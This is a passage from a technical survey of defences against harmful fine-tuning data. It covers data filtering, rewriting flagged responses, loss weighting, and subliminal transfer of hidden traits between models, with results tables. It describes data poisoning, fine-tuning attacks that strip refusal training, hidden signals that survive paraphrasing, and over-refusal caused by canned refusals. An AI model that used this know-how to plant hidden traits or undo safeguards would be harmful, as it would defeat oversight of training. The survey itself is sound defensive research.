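Removing the top 10% of the 25,000 examples did not change how often the model told users that their feelings were valid. This is hard to reconcile with the usual view of filtering, because about 50 examples (0.2%) paired the word "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", and the filter removed 2,500.

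Bold text allowed an even more direct test, because anyone can see which examples contain it. Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers from the training data and retrained the model, but the share of its answers that used bold did not fall. This suggests that a trait can persist after every visible instance is removed, though it was one test on one behaviour, and somebody should replicate it before a provider relies on it.

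They also trained adapters on coding problems alone and on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the behaviours appeared anyway, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Bold text and validation were weaker, and refusal did not increase at all. The researchers then took the examples that their judge and probe had linked most strongly to refusal and added them to the coding data. Refusal returned, which is good evidence that those examples taught it.

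### Two explanations

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failures. One is that fine-tuning teaches these habits through faint signals in nearly all the data, so no small group of examples is responsible. The other is that the model already had the habits before fine-tuning, as part of one or more assistant personas, and almost any assistant-like data brings those personas out.

They lean towards the persona explanation for OLMo 3. Its developers had already trained the starting model on 100 billion tokens rich in maths, code, instructions and reasoning, some of it from the same sources as the fine-tuning data. Starting the model's reasoning with the word "Okay" brought its measured behaviour closer to that of the fine-tuned model, as did counting only the answers in which it acted as a usable assistant. For some behaviours, these adjustments closed the whole gap, which suggests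 that fine-tuning had mainly made the model act as an assistant more often.

Gaps remained for bold text, validation and refusal. Fine-tuning may actually have taught these three, yet filtering worked only on refusal, so the persona explanation can't cover every case. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment from an earlier checkpoint, before the 100 billion tokens, filtering worked modestly better, especially for validation at 10% removal, as the persona explanation would predict.

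The researchers used one model family, a small share of the data and an adapter instead of full fine-tuning, which limits how far their results generalize. Their model gave usable assistant answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo model. If removing examples makes the model less able to act as an assistant, its scores on many behaviours fall at once, which makes a targeted effect harder to see. Full training on all the data might also teach habits that the small run only brought out.

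The exception matters most to the provider because the 500 harmful examples train the learner to comply with dangerous requests, and refusal is the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could trace to particular examples and remove. This result supports filtering explicit harm, but it is also a reason not to filter by topic. If the customer's file also contained 200 dangerous questions with proper refusals, a filter that scored only the prompts would drop them along with the 500 harmful examples, and the learner would lose the examples that reinforce refusal. The gatekeeper therefore has to score each prompt together with its response.

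The LLM judge was the most expensive scorer in this study, and probes found refusal examples about as well for much less money. But retraining cost more than any of the scoring, so a provider who finds a problem after training and then has to filter and retrain pays the largest expense twice.

### Filtering the pretraining data

The strongest evidence for filtering comes from pretraining, where a developer can keep a subject out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a final stage with more high-quality and specialist text. The models differed only in how the researchers had filtered the data to remove biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. Instead of testing for truly dangerous knowledge, the researchers tested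 for a harmless stand-in, using the multiple-choice test WMDP-Bio.

Their filter has two stages. A keyword search first passes any document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist of about 6,000, which cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then scores the rest, and the filter drops those that score above a threshold. Running the keyword search first saves computation, and the classifier used about 0.83% as much as training the model did.

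The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The stricter one skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the blocklist caught, 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final stage. The other also relied on the blocklist alone in pretraining but used the classifier in the final stage, where it dropped 4.96% of documents. With either version, the models scored near chance when completing WMDP-Bio answers without seeing the options. The paper reports no loss of unrelated ability, though EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* summary mentions a slight drop on MMLU with the stricter filter. Even a crude filter that tends to drop too much can therefore be acceptable when text is plentiful, but a customer with 10,000 examples has less data to spare.

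The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of biology papers they had filtered out. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models still knew less than the unfiltered one had known before the attack. Circuit breaking, a defence that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on a dangerous subject, failed after far less training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid it, while the same text gave the filtered models none of the missing knowledge.

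This is a much better record than the hardening methods in *A Few Steps Further* had, although the two studies measured different things. Those methods tried to keep a model from answering harmful requests, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep it from knowing the answer. Someone who downloads the weights can easily train the model to comply, but has to find good data to teach it a missing subject. The researchers note that WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and that truly dangerous data could be harder to assemble. They also concede that 10,000 steps is not much training for a capable attacker.

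Filtered models could still use information in their prompts. When given a passage containing the answer, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. An assistant with web search could find such passages. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using supplied passages, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

### Whether the protection grows with scale

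Rathi and Radford give some reason to expect filtering to work better on larger models. They filtered medical text from the pretraining data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With whole documents removed, the largest model needed about 30 times as much computation as an unfiltered model to predict medical text equally well. This multiple grew with model size, and filtering individual tokens instead, which is closer to loss weighting, raised it above 7,000.

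Other results are less favourable. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning could undo the effects of filtering at relatively low cost in models trained on protein sequences. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. It also questions whether filtering can work when harmful and useful abilities are closely linked, as with attacking and defending computer systems.

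At least in small models, a developer can make filtered knowledge much harder for an attacker to restore by also training the model against it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and trained against medical knowledge at intervals during pretraining. At one billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times more medical tokens to match an unfiltered model than after filtering alone.

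### Knowledge is easier to filter than behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that their success with filtering extends to preventing toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. Models trained without toxic text have not consistently resisted attacks better than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect the difference arises because precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, while a model can pick up a general tendency from almost any part and needs no exact knowledge to show it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

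This account fits Rosser and Lee's results fairly well and would explain why their filters couldn't remove a general habit of presenting both sides. Some behaviours, such as refusal, do depend on identifiable examples. A provider can test which kind of behaviour it is dealing with by removing the suspect examples from a small training run and comparing the result with a run where random examples were removed.

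*No Safe Dose* (2026) trained an image model on 1.5 million web images from which a safety classifier had removed every image it labelled unsafe. The model still produced unsafe images 23.1% of the time in the paper's tests. Further training on only safe images raised the rate of unsafe outputs for every model tested, including those trained on fully filtered data. A developer who filters the pretraining data therefore still needs some gate on later training.

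## Replace the training target with a trusted one

When a filter drops a dangerous prompt, the learner gets no lesson in how to answer it. Trusted re-labelling keeps the prompt and has the gatekeeper supply the target. In the update equation, a trusted target ỹᵢ takes the place of yᵢ, so the harmful response never enters the gradient. The gatekeeper can do this in four ways:

- correct a class label, such as "safe" or "unsafe"
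- blend the given label with a predicted one
- rewrite a document, keeping its information but changing its presentation
- regenerate a response, discarding the given answer and writing a new one to the same prompt

Label correction and blending come from research on classifiers, which choose among a fixed set of classes. Rewriting and regeneration suit language models, whose targets are long texts.

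### Correcting class labels

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, used a small trusted set to estimate how labels go wrong. Their method, gold loss correction, describes the errors with a corruption matrix C, whose entry Cᵢⱼ is the probability that an example of true class i carries the label j. It has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the untrusted labels, so that it learns to predict them, errors included.
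2. Run it on the trusted examples of each true class i and average its predicted probabilities. The averages form row i of C.
3. Train a new classifier on all the data. For untrusted examples, multiply its output s by Cᵀ before computing the loss. For trusted examples, use s unchanged.

Suppose a provider is training a guardrail model on prompts that careless annotators labelled, and the estimated matrix is:

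| | Labelled safe | Labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Truly unsafe | 0.4 | 0.6 |

An ordinary classifier learns to match the labels, so it gives a clearly unsafe prompt only a 0.6 probability of being unsafe. The correction turns the output s = (0, 1), meaning "certainly unsafe", into Cᵀs = (0.4, 0.6). This matches the labels exactly, so the classifier can be certain and correct without raising its loss. The method changes the prediction that the loss compares with the label, not the label itself.

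The researchers treated 5% of the examples in a two-class set of film reviews as trusted and flipped a growing share of the other labels. The average error across corruption levels was 50.2% without correction, 45.4% when training on the trusted examples alone and 24.9% with gold loss correction.

Using a single matrix assumes that errors depend only on the true class, but a malicious customer chooses which examples to corrupt. A matrix for whole responses would also need a row for every possible response. The method therefore suits a guardrail's training labels better than the customer's file.

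### Why a doubtful label doesn't vouch for its replacement

Blending mixes the given label y with a model's prediction q:

ỹ = λy + (1 − λ)q

λ, between 0 and 1, is the trust placed in the given label. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a version in which a classifier trained only on trusted data supplied q. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, a 5% trusted set holds only about 25 images per class. With random label errors, blending gave an average error of 87.5%, compared with 48.8% for training on the bad labels unchanged.

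Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, trace such failures to the formula, in which lowering λ automatically gives q more weight, even if q is no better than the label. In many methods, q comes from the model being trained, which has learned from the same bad labels. On a version of CIFAR-100 with human labelling errors, they found that among the examples whose labels seemed cleanest, the prediction matched the given label 99.7% of the time but was correct only 74.7% of the time.

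The method would have kept those labels, so the result shows copying rather than a failed correction. A test on mislabelled images is more direct. With noise in half the labels of CIFAR-10, 99.7% of mislabelled images were closer, in the deepest layer measured, to the average image of the wrong class than to that of the right one.

They fix this by scoring the label and the prediction separately. The label gets weight s and the prediction gets weight (1 − s)r, where s is trust in the label and r is trust in the prediction. If s is 0.1 and r is 0.2, the old formula would give the prediction a weight of 0.9. The new formula gives it 0.18, so the whole example has a weight of only 0.28 in the loss. This raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 points. The gain may be modest because r is just the model's own confidence.

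The same reasoning applies to a flagged response. The flag is evidence against the original response, but the provider still has to check its replacement. A trusted model that never trained on the customer's data at least won't have learned errors from it.

### Rewriting documents

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents for harm from 0 to 5 and had LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, rewrite the unsafe ones in explanatory formats such as lessons and podcasts. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The rewritten text came to more than 100 billion tokens. The researchers also turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those dialogues into essays on why the request was wrong.

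They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures, then gave each the same safety training. At that point all the models complied with almost no harmful requests. The differences appeared after further fine-tuning on school maths:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
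| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral essays | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model less robust than no filtering, but adding the rewritten text made it more robust than either. Rewriting accounts for about 5 of the 19 points between raw text and the full mixture, and the refusals and essays account for the rest. The paper's main figure of 8.4% also depends on tags that marked harmful passages during pretraining.

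These results are consistent with those of O'Brien and colleagues, who used filtering to keep biological knowledge out of a model. Maini and colleagues designed their rewriting to preserve facts, so it would be the wrong gate for a developer who wants to keep certain knowledge out of a model.

### Regenerating responses

A provider training on a customer's file will usually want to replace only the responses. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi et al., 2025) did this for chatbots trained on conversations that might contain abuse. In the harder of its two tests, 10% of the 22,000 training examples had toxic responses, such as agreeing with an abusive remark or ignoring signs that a user might self-harm. A classifier flagged examples, and the researchers either deleted them, replaced each response with the same canned apology, or had a safety-trained model write a new reply that fit the conversation.

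LLaMA-2-Chat gave toxic replies to 13.1% of toxic prompts after training on clean data and 59.6% after training on the contaminated data. The defences gave these rates:

| Classifier | Delete | Canned reply | Tailored reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 44.1% | 6.5% | 7.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 53.0% | 14.4% | 19.5% |
| Google's Perspective | 51.7% | 13.7% | 16.9% |

Within each row the classifier caught the same examples, so the improvement comes from what the learner saw in their place. The replacements probably taught the learner a way to answer toxic remarks, and this outweighed the effect of the examples the classifier missed. The model that judged the replies caught only about 60% of toxic ones, so the true rates are likely higher, but this should affect all the methods. A further round of DPO, which trained the learner to prefer each replacement to the original response,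 lowered the rate to 3.2%. With DPO but no replacement data in the main training, the rate was 30.9%.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared the operations on identical examples. They used influence functions, which estimate how a small change in an example's weight would change the model's behaviour, to pick 2.5% of the training data from each end of the ranking. They then retrained OLMo2-7B from the same starting point with those examples deleted, counted twice or given new responses. The scores below are for safety on one set of harmful prompts, where higher is better:

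| Change to 2.5% of the data | Examples chosen by influence | Examples chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Count twice | 0.779 to 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Give a safe response | 0.831 to 0.880 | 0.795 |
| Give an unsafe response | 0.334 to 0.471 | 0.346 |

Safe responses helped only on well-chosen examples, while unsafe responses did severe damage even on random ones. A filter that wrongly deleted 2.5% of the data would barely have changed this model's safety, but a faulty or compromised rewriter could have ruined it. Re-labelling therefore requires much more trust in the gatekeeper than filtering does.

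The safest model also did worse on XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Its score fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

### New errors and costs

Training on canned refusals can easily cause over-refusal. The guardrail that Huang and colleagues measured would flag about 807 of the customer's examples, 346 of them harmless. A filter would simply discard those 346 along with the harmful ones, but replacing their responses with canned refusals would train the model to refuse the customer's ordinary questions.

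The provider can avoid most of this by having an aligned model answer each flagged prompt as it normally would. The model should refuse the dangerous prompts and answer the business ones, though its answers may lack the customer's facts or house style.

Writing 807 responses takes almost no computation. Once they had the replacement data, Cheruvu and colleagues needed 2.49 hours on two GPUs for fine-tuning and DPO together, compared with 1.22 hours for ordinary fine-tuning. Rewriting pretraining data takes far more computation. By the usual rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per weight to generate a token and six to train on one. Generating each token with the 8-billion-parameter rewriter therefore took roughly 1.6 times as much computation as training the 1.7-billion-parameter learner on it once. It is also impossible to check 100 billion tokens by hand, so most of the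 rewriter's factual mistakes will go unnoticed.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The main objection to trusted re-labelling is that a gatekeeper may pass on its own unwanted traits in text that looks harmless. This is subliminal learning, and experiments on it usually follow the procedure that Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*:

1. Tell a teacher model, in its system prompt, that it loves a certain animal.
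2. Have it continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard any output that contains anything but numbers in the right format.
4. Fine-tune a student on the rest, without the system prompt.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

In the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, student models chose owls 48 percentage points more often after being trained on the outputs of a teacher model that preferred owls. Misaligned teachers passed on misalignment in the same way.

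Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, ran the test closest to trusted rewriting. A GPT-4.1 nano teacher with a preference for one animal paraphrased 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A judge model discarded paraphrases that strayed from the original meaning, and keyword filters removed references to the preferred animal. The researchers then trained a student, another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 paraphrases. Compared with paraphrases from a neutral teacher, those from the dolphin-loving teacher raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 points, and those from the eagle-loving teacher raised its preference for eagles by 11.1. The effects for wolves and elephants were below three points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

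The effect was almost as strong, at 18.1 points, when the sentences insulted dolphins. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced transfer through paraphrases in Llama-3.1-8B, using a preference for tigers as the trait. These traits are trivial, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions could also pass on a skill, raising a student's accuracy at counting letters by 16.8 points.

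In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that hidden traits can transfer through full fine-tuning as well as through LoRA. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a model with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned model 3%. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Nief and colleagues had concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA, but they compared adapters of different ranks at a single learning rate, while Feng, Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each. Penalties that kept the weights near their starting point made transfer stronger, in one run raising how often a model with a rank-128 adapter named cats from 0% to 78%, so a provider can't count on limiting drift to block hidden traits.

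Nief and colleagues found that a student's preference for wolves reached 50.4% under the system prompt used in training but only 12.9% with no system prompt. A provider who tests under a different prompt may therefore miss an inherited trait.

### Using a teacher from another model family

The usual reply is to choose a gatekeeper from a different model family. It rests on Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which starts from shared weights. In a simplified version, the student starts at θ₀ and the teacher is at θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. Let J be the matrix of how the outputs on some prompt change with the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and a gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap of that step with Δ is

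Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So imitating the teacher on any prompt, even an unrelated one, moves the student towards the teacher's trait or leaves it where it was. The argument doesn't apply if the two models have different starting weights. It also implies that a frozen copy of the learner can't pass on anything new, because Δ is zero, unless a system prompt gives the copy a new trait. This is reassuring about methods that mix the aligned model's own responses into training.

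Most of the evidence from sampled text supports the reply. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, compared with a few percent for the Llama student. In *Beyond Owls*, a Nemotron student scored 9.5% at letter counting, compared with 9.3% for its control.

Using a teacher from a different model family than the student reduces the risk without removing it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students and counted those whose preference ended up higher than every control's. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students exceeded every control, with a median rise of 35.3 points. When one was Pythia and the other was OLMo, which has a different architecture, 14% did, with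 a median rise of 2.5 points and a maximum of 18.9.

The protection from using a different model family seems to depend on the student seeing only sampled text. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage in passing on a preference, and the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. A provider relying on a different family should therefore train the student on the gatekeeper's written answers, not its full probabilities.

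Hidden preferences in ordinary prose are harder to stop. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that some crossed model families and survived both filtering and paraphrasing by another model. Conmy (2026) and Casademunt and colleagues (2026) attribute the transfer between families to faint cues in the meaning of the text. In one test by Feng and colleagues, filtering with a stricter judge roughly halved the transfer, which is consistent with this explanation. If the explanation is right, a paraphrase can preserve a customer's hidden signal because it preserves the meaning. Having the gatekeeper write a new response from the prompt, without the original answer, should remove more of the signal.

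Checking a dataset as a whole can reveal what checks on single examples miss. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) converted each response into a vector that represents its meaning, subtracted the vector for a clean model's response to the same prompt, and averaged the differences. They then looked for the topics closest to the average. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.83 at identifying the hidden topic when they compared against a clean version of the teacher, and 0.46 when they compared against other models. A provider worried about its own gatekeeper has no clean version of it, so 0.46 is the better guide. Every example in these datasets came from a biased teacher, and a dataset with only some biased examples would probably be harder to catch.

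## Weight the loss by example or by token

Weighting the loss requires less skill from the gatekeeper than writing trusted answers, because the gatekeeper only has to judge how much the learner should learn from each existing answer, not write a good one itself. In the update equation, this weight is wᵢ, which multiplies the gradient of example i.

Filtering is a special case of weighting. *Filter-then-Weight* (Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues, 2026) points out that restricting the weights to 0 and 1 gives ordinary data selection. Weights in between let a gatekeeper reduce a doubtful example's influence without dropping it, but they have to be small to beat a filter. If a gatekeeper gives all 500 harmful examples in the customer's file a weight of 0.1, together they count for about as much as 50 full examples, while the guardrail that Huang and colleagues measured would let through 39 of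 them.

The weights can come from a trusted set, by checking which examples conflict with it, or from a model's own judgement of each response.

### Weights from a trusted set

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, choose new weights at every training step by looking one step ahead:

1. Give each example in the batch a trial weight εᵢ, starting at zero.
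2. Work out where a step with those weights would take the learner: θ̂ = θ − α Σᵢ εᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ), where α is the step size.
3. Compute how the loss on the trusted set, L_T, would change as each εᵢ rises from zero. The answer is −α ∇L_T(θ) · ∇ℓᵢ(θ).
4. Set wᵢ in proportion to max(0, ∇L_T · ∇ℓᵢ), scale the batch's weights to sum to 1 and take the real step.

An example counts only if training on it would also lower the trusted loss. The procedure takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

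In tests on image classifiers, with 40% of CIFAR-10 labels changed at random, ordinary training reached 68.0% accuracy and the method reached 86.9%. Random weights reached 86.1%, so most of the gain came from making the bad labels harder to memorise rather than from finding them. When the bad labels all pointed to one class, which is closer to what an attacker would do, random weights reached 69.5% and the method, using ten clean images per class, reached 86.7%.

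Methods that weight each example by how closely its gradient aligns with those of a trusted set need that set to resemble the work the finished model will do. A provider's trusted set often contains only dangerous questions paired with refusals. The gradient of an invoice-processing example may be almost at right angles to the gradient of a refusal, in which case its weight is close to zero or mostly noise.

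Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, look beyond the next step. They want weights σᵢ(ω) such that a model fully trained on the weighted data would fit the trusted set well:

choose ω to minimise L_T(θ*(ω)), where θ*(ω) minimises Σᵢ σᵢ(ω) ℓᵢ(θ)

Solving this directly would mean retraining the model for every candidate ω. SEAL instead trains two copies side by side. One copy, θ, learns from the trusted set and the weighted customer data, and the other, θ̂, learns from the weighted customer data alone. After each example j, the update is

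ω ← ω − α [ ℓⱼ(θ) − ℓⱼ(θ̂) ] ∇σⱼ(ω)

SEAL lowers an example's rank when its loss is higher under the copy that also has to fit the trusted set than under the second copy, because such an example probably conflicts with the trusted set. The experiments use a version that needs less compute, which drops the second copy and assumes its loss is zero. At the end, SEAL discards the soft weights, keeps the top-ranked share of the data and trains on it normally, so the learner's data passes through a hard filter.

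The main test mixed 90,000 ordinary instructions with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones, and SEAL kept 80% of them. On the harmful prompts in HEx-PHI, GPT-4 preferred the resulting Llama-3-8B model's answers 69.3% of the time over those of a model trained on all the data. When the 80% was chosen at random, the figure was 56.3%.

The set-up favoured SEAL because the share of data it kept almost exactly matched the share of ordinary instructions, and its trusted set was 112,000 more examples from the same source as those instructions. SEAL failed badly in the maths mix described earlier, possibly because the trusted examples were about safety while the harmless ones were about maths. Keeping less data also removes most of SEAL's advantage. On another model, keeping a random 20% improved safety by 15.2 points over using everything, while keeping the 20% SEAL chose improved it by at most 14.5.

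### Comparing losses within the file

The Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS), from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, keeps the soft weights and learns them while it trains the learner. It treats each weight as an unknown to infer from the trusted set and the customer's file. Each cycle has two updates:

1. Train the learner on a batch of trusted examples and a weighted batch of customer examples.
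2. Adjust the weights according to the learner's loss on each customer example.

Both updates include a little random noise, so that after many cycles the weights are a sample from the values the data make plausible.

The details of the second update decide whether the method works. If the loss is simply multiplied by wᵢ, the gradient step lowers wᵢ by an amount proportional to ℓᵢ. Losses are positive, so every weight falls, including those of the good examples, and the learner ends up learning little from anybody. Passing each wᵢ through a sigmoid function has the same problem. BDS uses a softmax, which makes the weights σᵢ sum to 1, and the direction of the update becomes

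−σᵢ ( ℓᵢ − Σₖ σₖ ℓₖ )

The sum is the weighted average loss, so the update raises an example's weight if its loss is below that average and lowers it if its loss is above. If four examples have equal weights, and three have a loss of 0.5 while a harmful one has a loss of 2.5, the average is 1. The update then raises each good example's wᵢ by 0.125 times the step size and lowers the harmful one's by 0.375 times the step size.

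Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples of a sentiment task, with 1,000 trusted examples. Their harmful score is the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a moderation model flags. When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, plain training scored 61.7, Booster scored 25.5 and BDS scored 1.3. In a test with 10% harmful data, BDS scored 1.7 with only 100 trusted examples.

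BDS also scored 1.8 when the whole file was harmful, a result that is hard to attribute to the weights. They always sum to 1, so BDS can weight some harmful examples more than others but can't set every weight to zero. Most of the protection in that case probably came from the trusted examples that BDS trains on at the same time.

A high loss can also mean either that an example is badly labelled or that it is rare. Ren and colleagues noted in 2018 that methods for bad labels favour examples with low losses, while methods for rare classes favour those with high losses. BDS may therefore mistake a customer's most unusual legitimate examples, such as a rare contract clause, for harmful ones. If it gave them too little weight, average accuracy on the task would hardly change.

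Separate weights for every example also have to be learned again for each customer. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes an older remedy from image classification, learning one function to turn an example's loss into a weight. One version of BDS trains a small language model to read an example and output its weight. After training on the sentiment task, this model set the weights for a news-classification task without retraining, and the harmful score was 2.8. Reusing the model this way would suit a service with thousands of customers, though the harmful examples in both tasks came from the same collection, BeaverTails.

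The evidence is limited for data that merely looks benign. With no harmful examples in the sentiment file, BDS scored 1.1 and plain training scored only 1.3, so there was almost no harm to prevent. On a benign instruction set, SEAL did slightly worse on HEx-PHI (52.6%) than random selection (53.5%).

### Why negative weights are dangerous

Ren and colleagues ruled out giving negative weights to examples that pull against the trusted set, because minimising a negative loss tends to be unstable. A negative weight trains the learner away from an example, and because cross-entropy has no upper limit, the learner can always lower the total loss by making that response even less likely.

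*Filter-then-Weight* shows a second way to get into trouble. For each step it first picks a varied subset of candidate examples, then chooses the weights whose combined gradient comes closest to the gradient on a target set:

minimise over w ≥ 0:  ‖ g_T − P( Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ ) ‖² + λ‖w‖²

Here g_T is the target gradient, gᵢ is the gradient of example i, and P is the optimiser's rescaling. When Wang and colleagues removed the condition w ≥ 0, training diverged within a few hundred steps.

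A small case that leaves out P and the λ term shows why. Suppose two examples have the nearly parallel gradients (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and the target is (0, 1). Weights of −10 and +10 match the target exactly. If noise changes the second gradient to (1.1, 0.1), the same weights produce (1, 1), so an error of 0.1 in the gradient becomes an error of 1 in the weighted sum. With non-negative weights, the best choice is 0 and about 0.1. The match is poor, but a little noise in the gradients changes the sum only slightly.

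These experiments tested knowledge and question answering, not safety, and soft weights helped only modestly. On TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, the full method scored 48.7 and selection without weighting scored 46.9, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 0.9 across runs. Weighting made the average slightly worse when the researchers ignored the optimiser's rescaling. Turning a filter's verdicts into finer weights may therefore not improve the result by itself.

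### Letting the learner set its own weights

An aligned learner already has an opinion about dangerous requests, since it would rather refuse them. Nguyen and colleagues use that preference in Antibody. For every example they compare the learner's probability of giving the customer's answer y with its probability of giving a stock refusal y_r, then apply a softmax across the batch:

rᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π(y_r | xᵢ) ]

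wᵢ = exp(rᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ / τ)

The temperature τ sets how sharply the weights differ. Suppose τ = 1, three business examples score 2, and a harmful one scores −2. The harmful example then gets a weight of 0.006, instead of 0.25 in a plain average.

This gate can fail because the model that sets the weights is itself being trained. If the model drifts until the harmful example also scores 2, that example's weight returns to 0.25, and the gate stops suppressing it just when the provider needs that protection. Antibody therefore prepares the model beforehand, during alignment. One added loss term makes the harmful loss flat around the model's current parameters, so that harmful gradients start small. Another trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step.

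Nguyen and colleagues added the parts one at a time, using Llama-2-7B and a file of maths problems that was 20% harmful:

| Training | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| Plain | 23.94 |
| With the flatness term in alignment | 13.02 |
| With loss weights as well | 4.44 |
| With the refusal term as well | 1.24 |

The weights remove 8.6 of the 22.7 points, and the preparation removes the rest. A provider can't add Antibody to a finished model without another round of alignment.

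With Antibody, the harmful score stayed below 1.3 at every share of harmful examples tested, up to 25%, but it reached 24.2 on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. Antibody compares the total probability of an answer with that of a short refusal, and long answers have low total probabilities even when they are harmless. This may have narrowed the gap between good and bad examples, but the AlpacaEval runs also lasted 100 epochs instead of 20, which could have raised the score too. Like BDS, Antibody only ranks examples against each other, so the weights still sum to 1 in a batch where every example is harmful.

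### STAR-DSS scores a response as it unfolds

A guardrail model avoids both problems. It is frozen, so the customer's data can't change it, and it gives an absolute score, so it can reject an entire file. The weakness of guardrail filtering, as the misleading passages showed, is that one verdict has to cover a whole response. STAR-DSS, the method that *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* proposes, has the guardrail score each response repeatedly as it grows:

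1. Divide the response into chunks of M tokens. The main experiments use M = 5.
2. After each chunk k, show the guardrail the prompt and everything in the response so far. Turn its raw scores into a probability Vₖ that the partial response is safe.
3. Use Vₖ to divide the loss on that chunk between imitating the customer's tokens and staying close to the reference model.

For chunk k the loss is

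Lₖ = Vₖ · CEₖ + (1 − Vₖ) · λ · KLₖ

CEₖ is the usual cross-entropy, summed over the chunk's tokens. KLₖ is the divergence of the learner's next-token probabilities from the reference model's, summed over the same positions. It can be computed exactly because each position requires a sum over only the vocabulary, not every possible response. λ is 0.5.

Consider a response that opens with a refusal and then complies. Suppose the values partway through training are:

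| | Chunk 1, refusing | Chunk 2, complying |
|---|---|---|
| V | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| CE | 1.0 | 15.0 |
| KL | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| V × CE | 0.980 | 0.450 |
| (1 − V) × 0.5 × KL | 0.001 | 0.097 |
| Loss | 0.981 | 0.547 |

Plain training would give the refusal chunk a loss of 1 and the harmful chunk a loss of 15, so the harmful chunk would account for most of the loss. STAR-DSS cuts the harmful chunk's cross-entropy from 15 to 0.45 and barely changes the refusal's. The KL term has no effect at the first step, when the learner and the reference model are identical, and has more effect as the learner drifts from the reference.

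The KL term pulls the learner towards what the reference model would have done, which isn't always to refuse. When given a compliant opening to continue, the untrained model answered only 13.3% of AdvBench prompts safely. So once a training response is well into its harmful part, the KL term mostly keeps the learner from changing. A trusted rewrite would give the learner a better continuation to imitate.

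### Results on harmful and mixed files

The hardest test used PureBad, the all-harmful file from the filtering experiments, with no trusted examples. In the table, Deep Token is an earlier method that applies a fixed, strong KL penalty to the first five tokens of every response.

| Method | HEx-PHI safety | AdvBench safety |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 4.85% | 3.27% |
| Deep Token | 35.76% | 51.54% |
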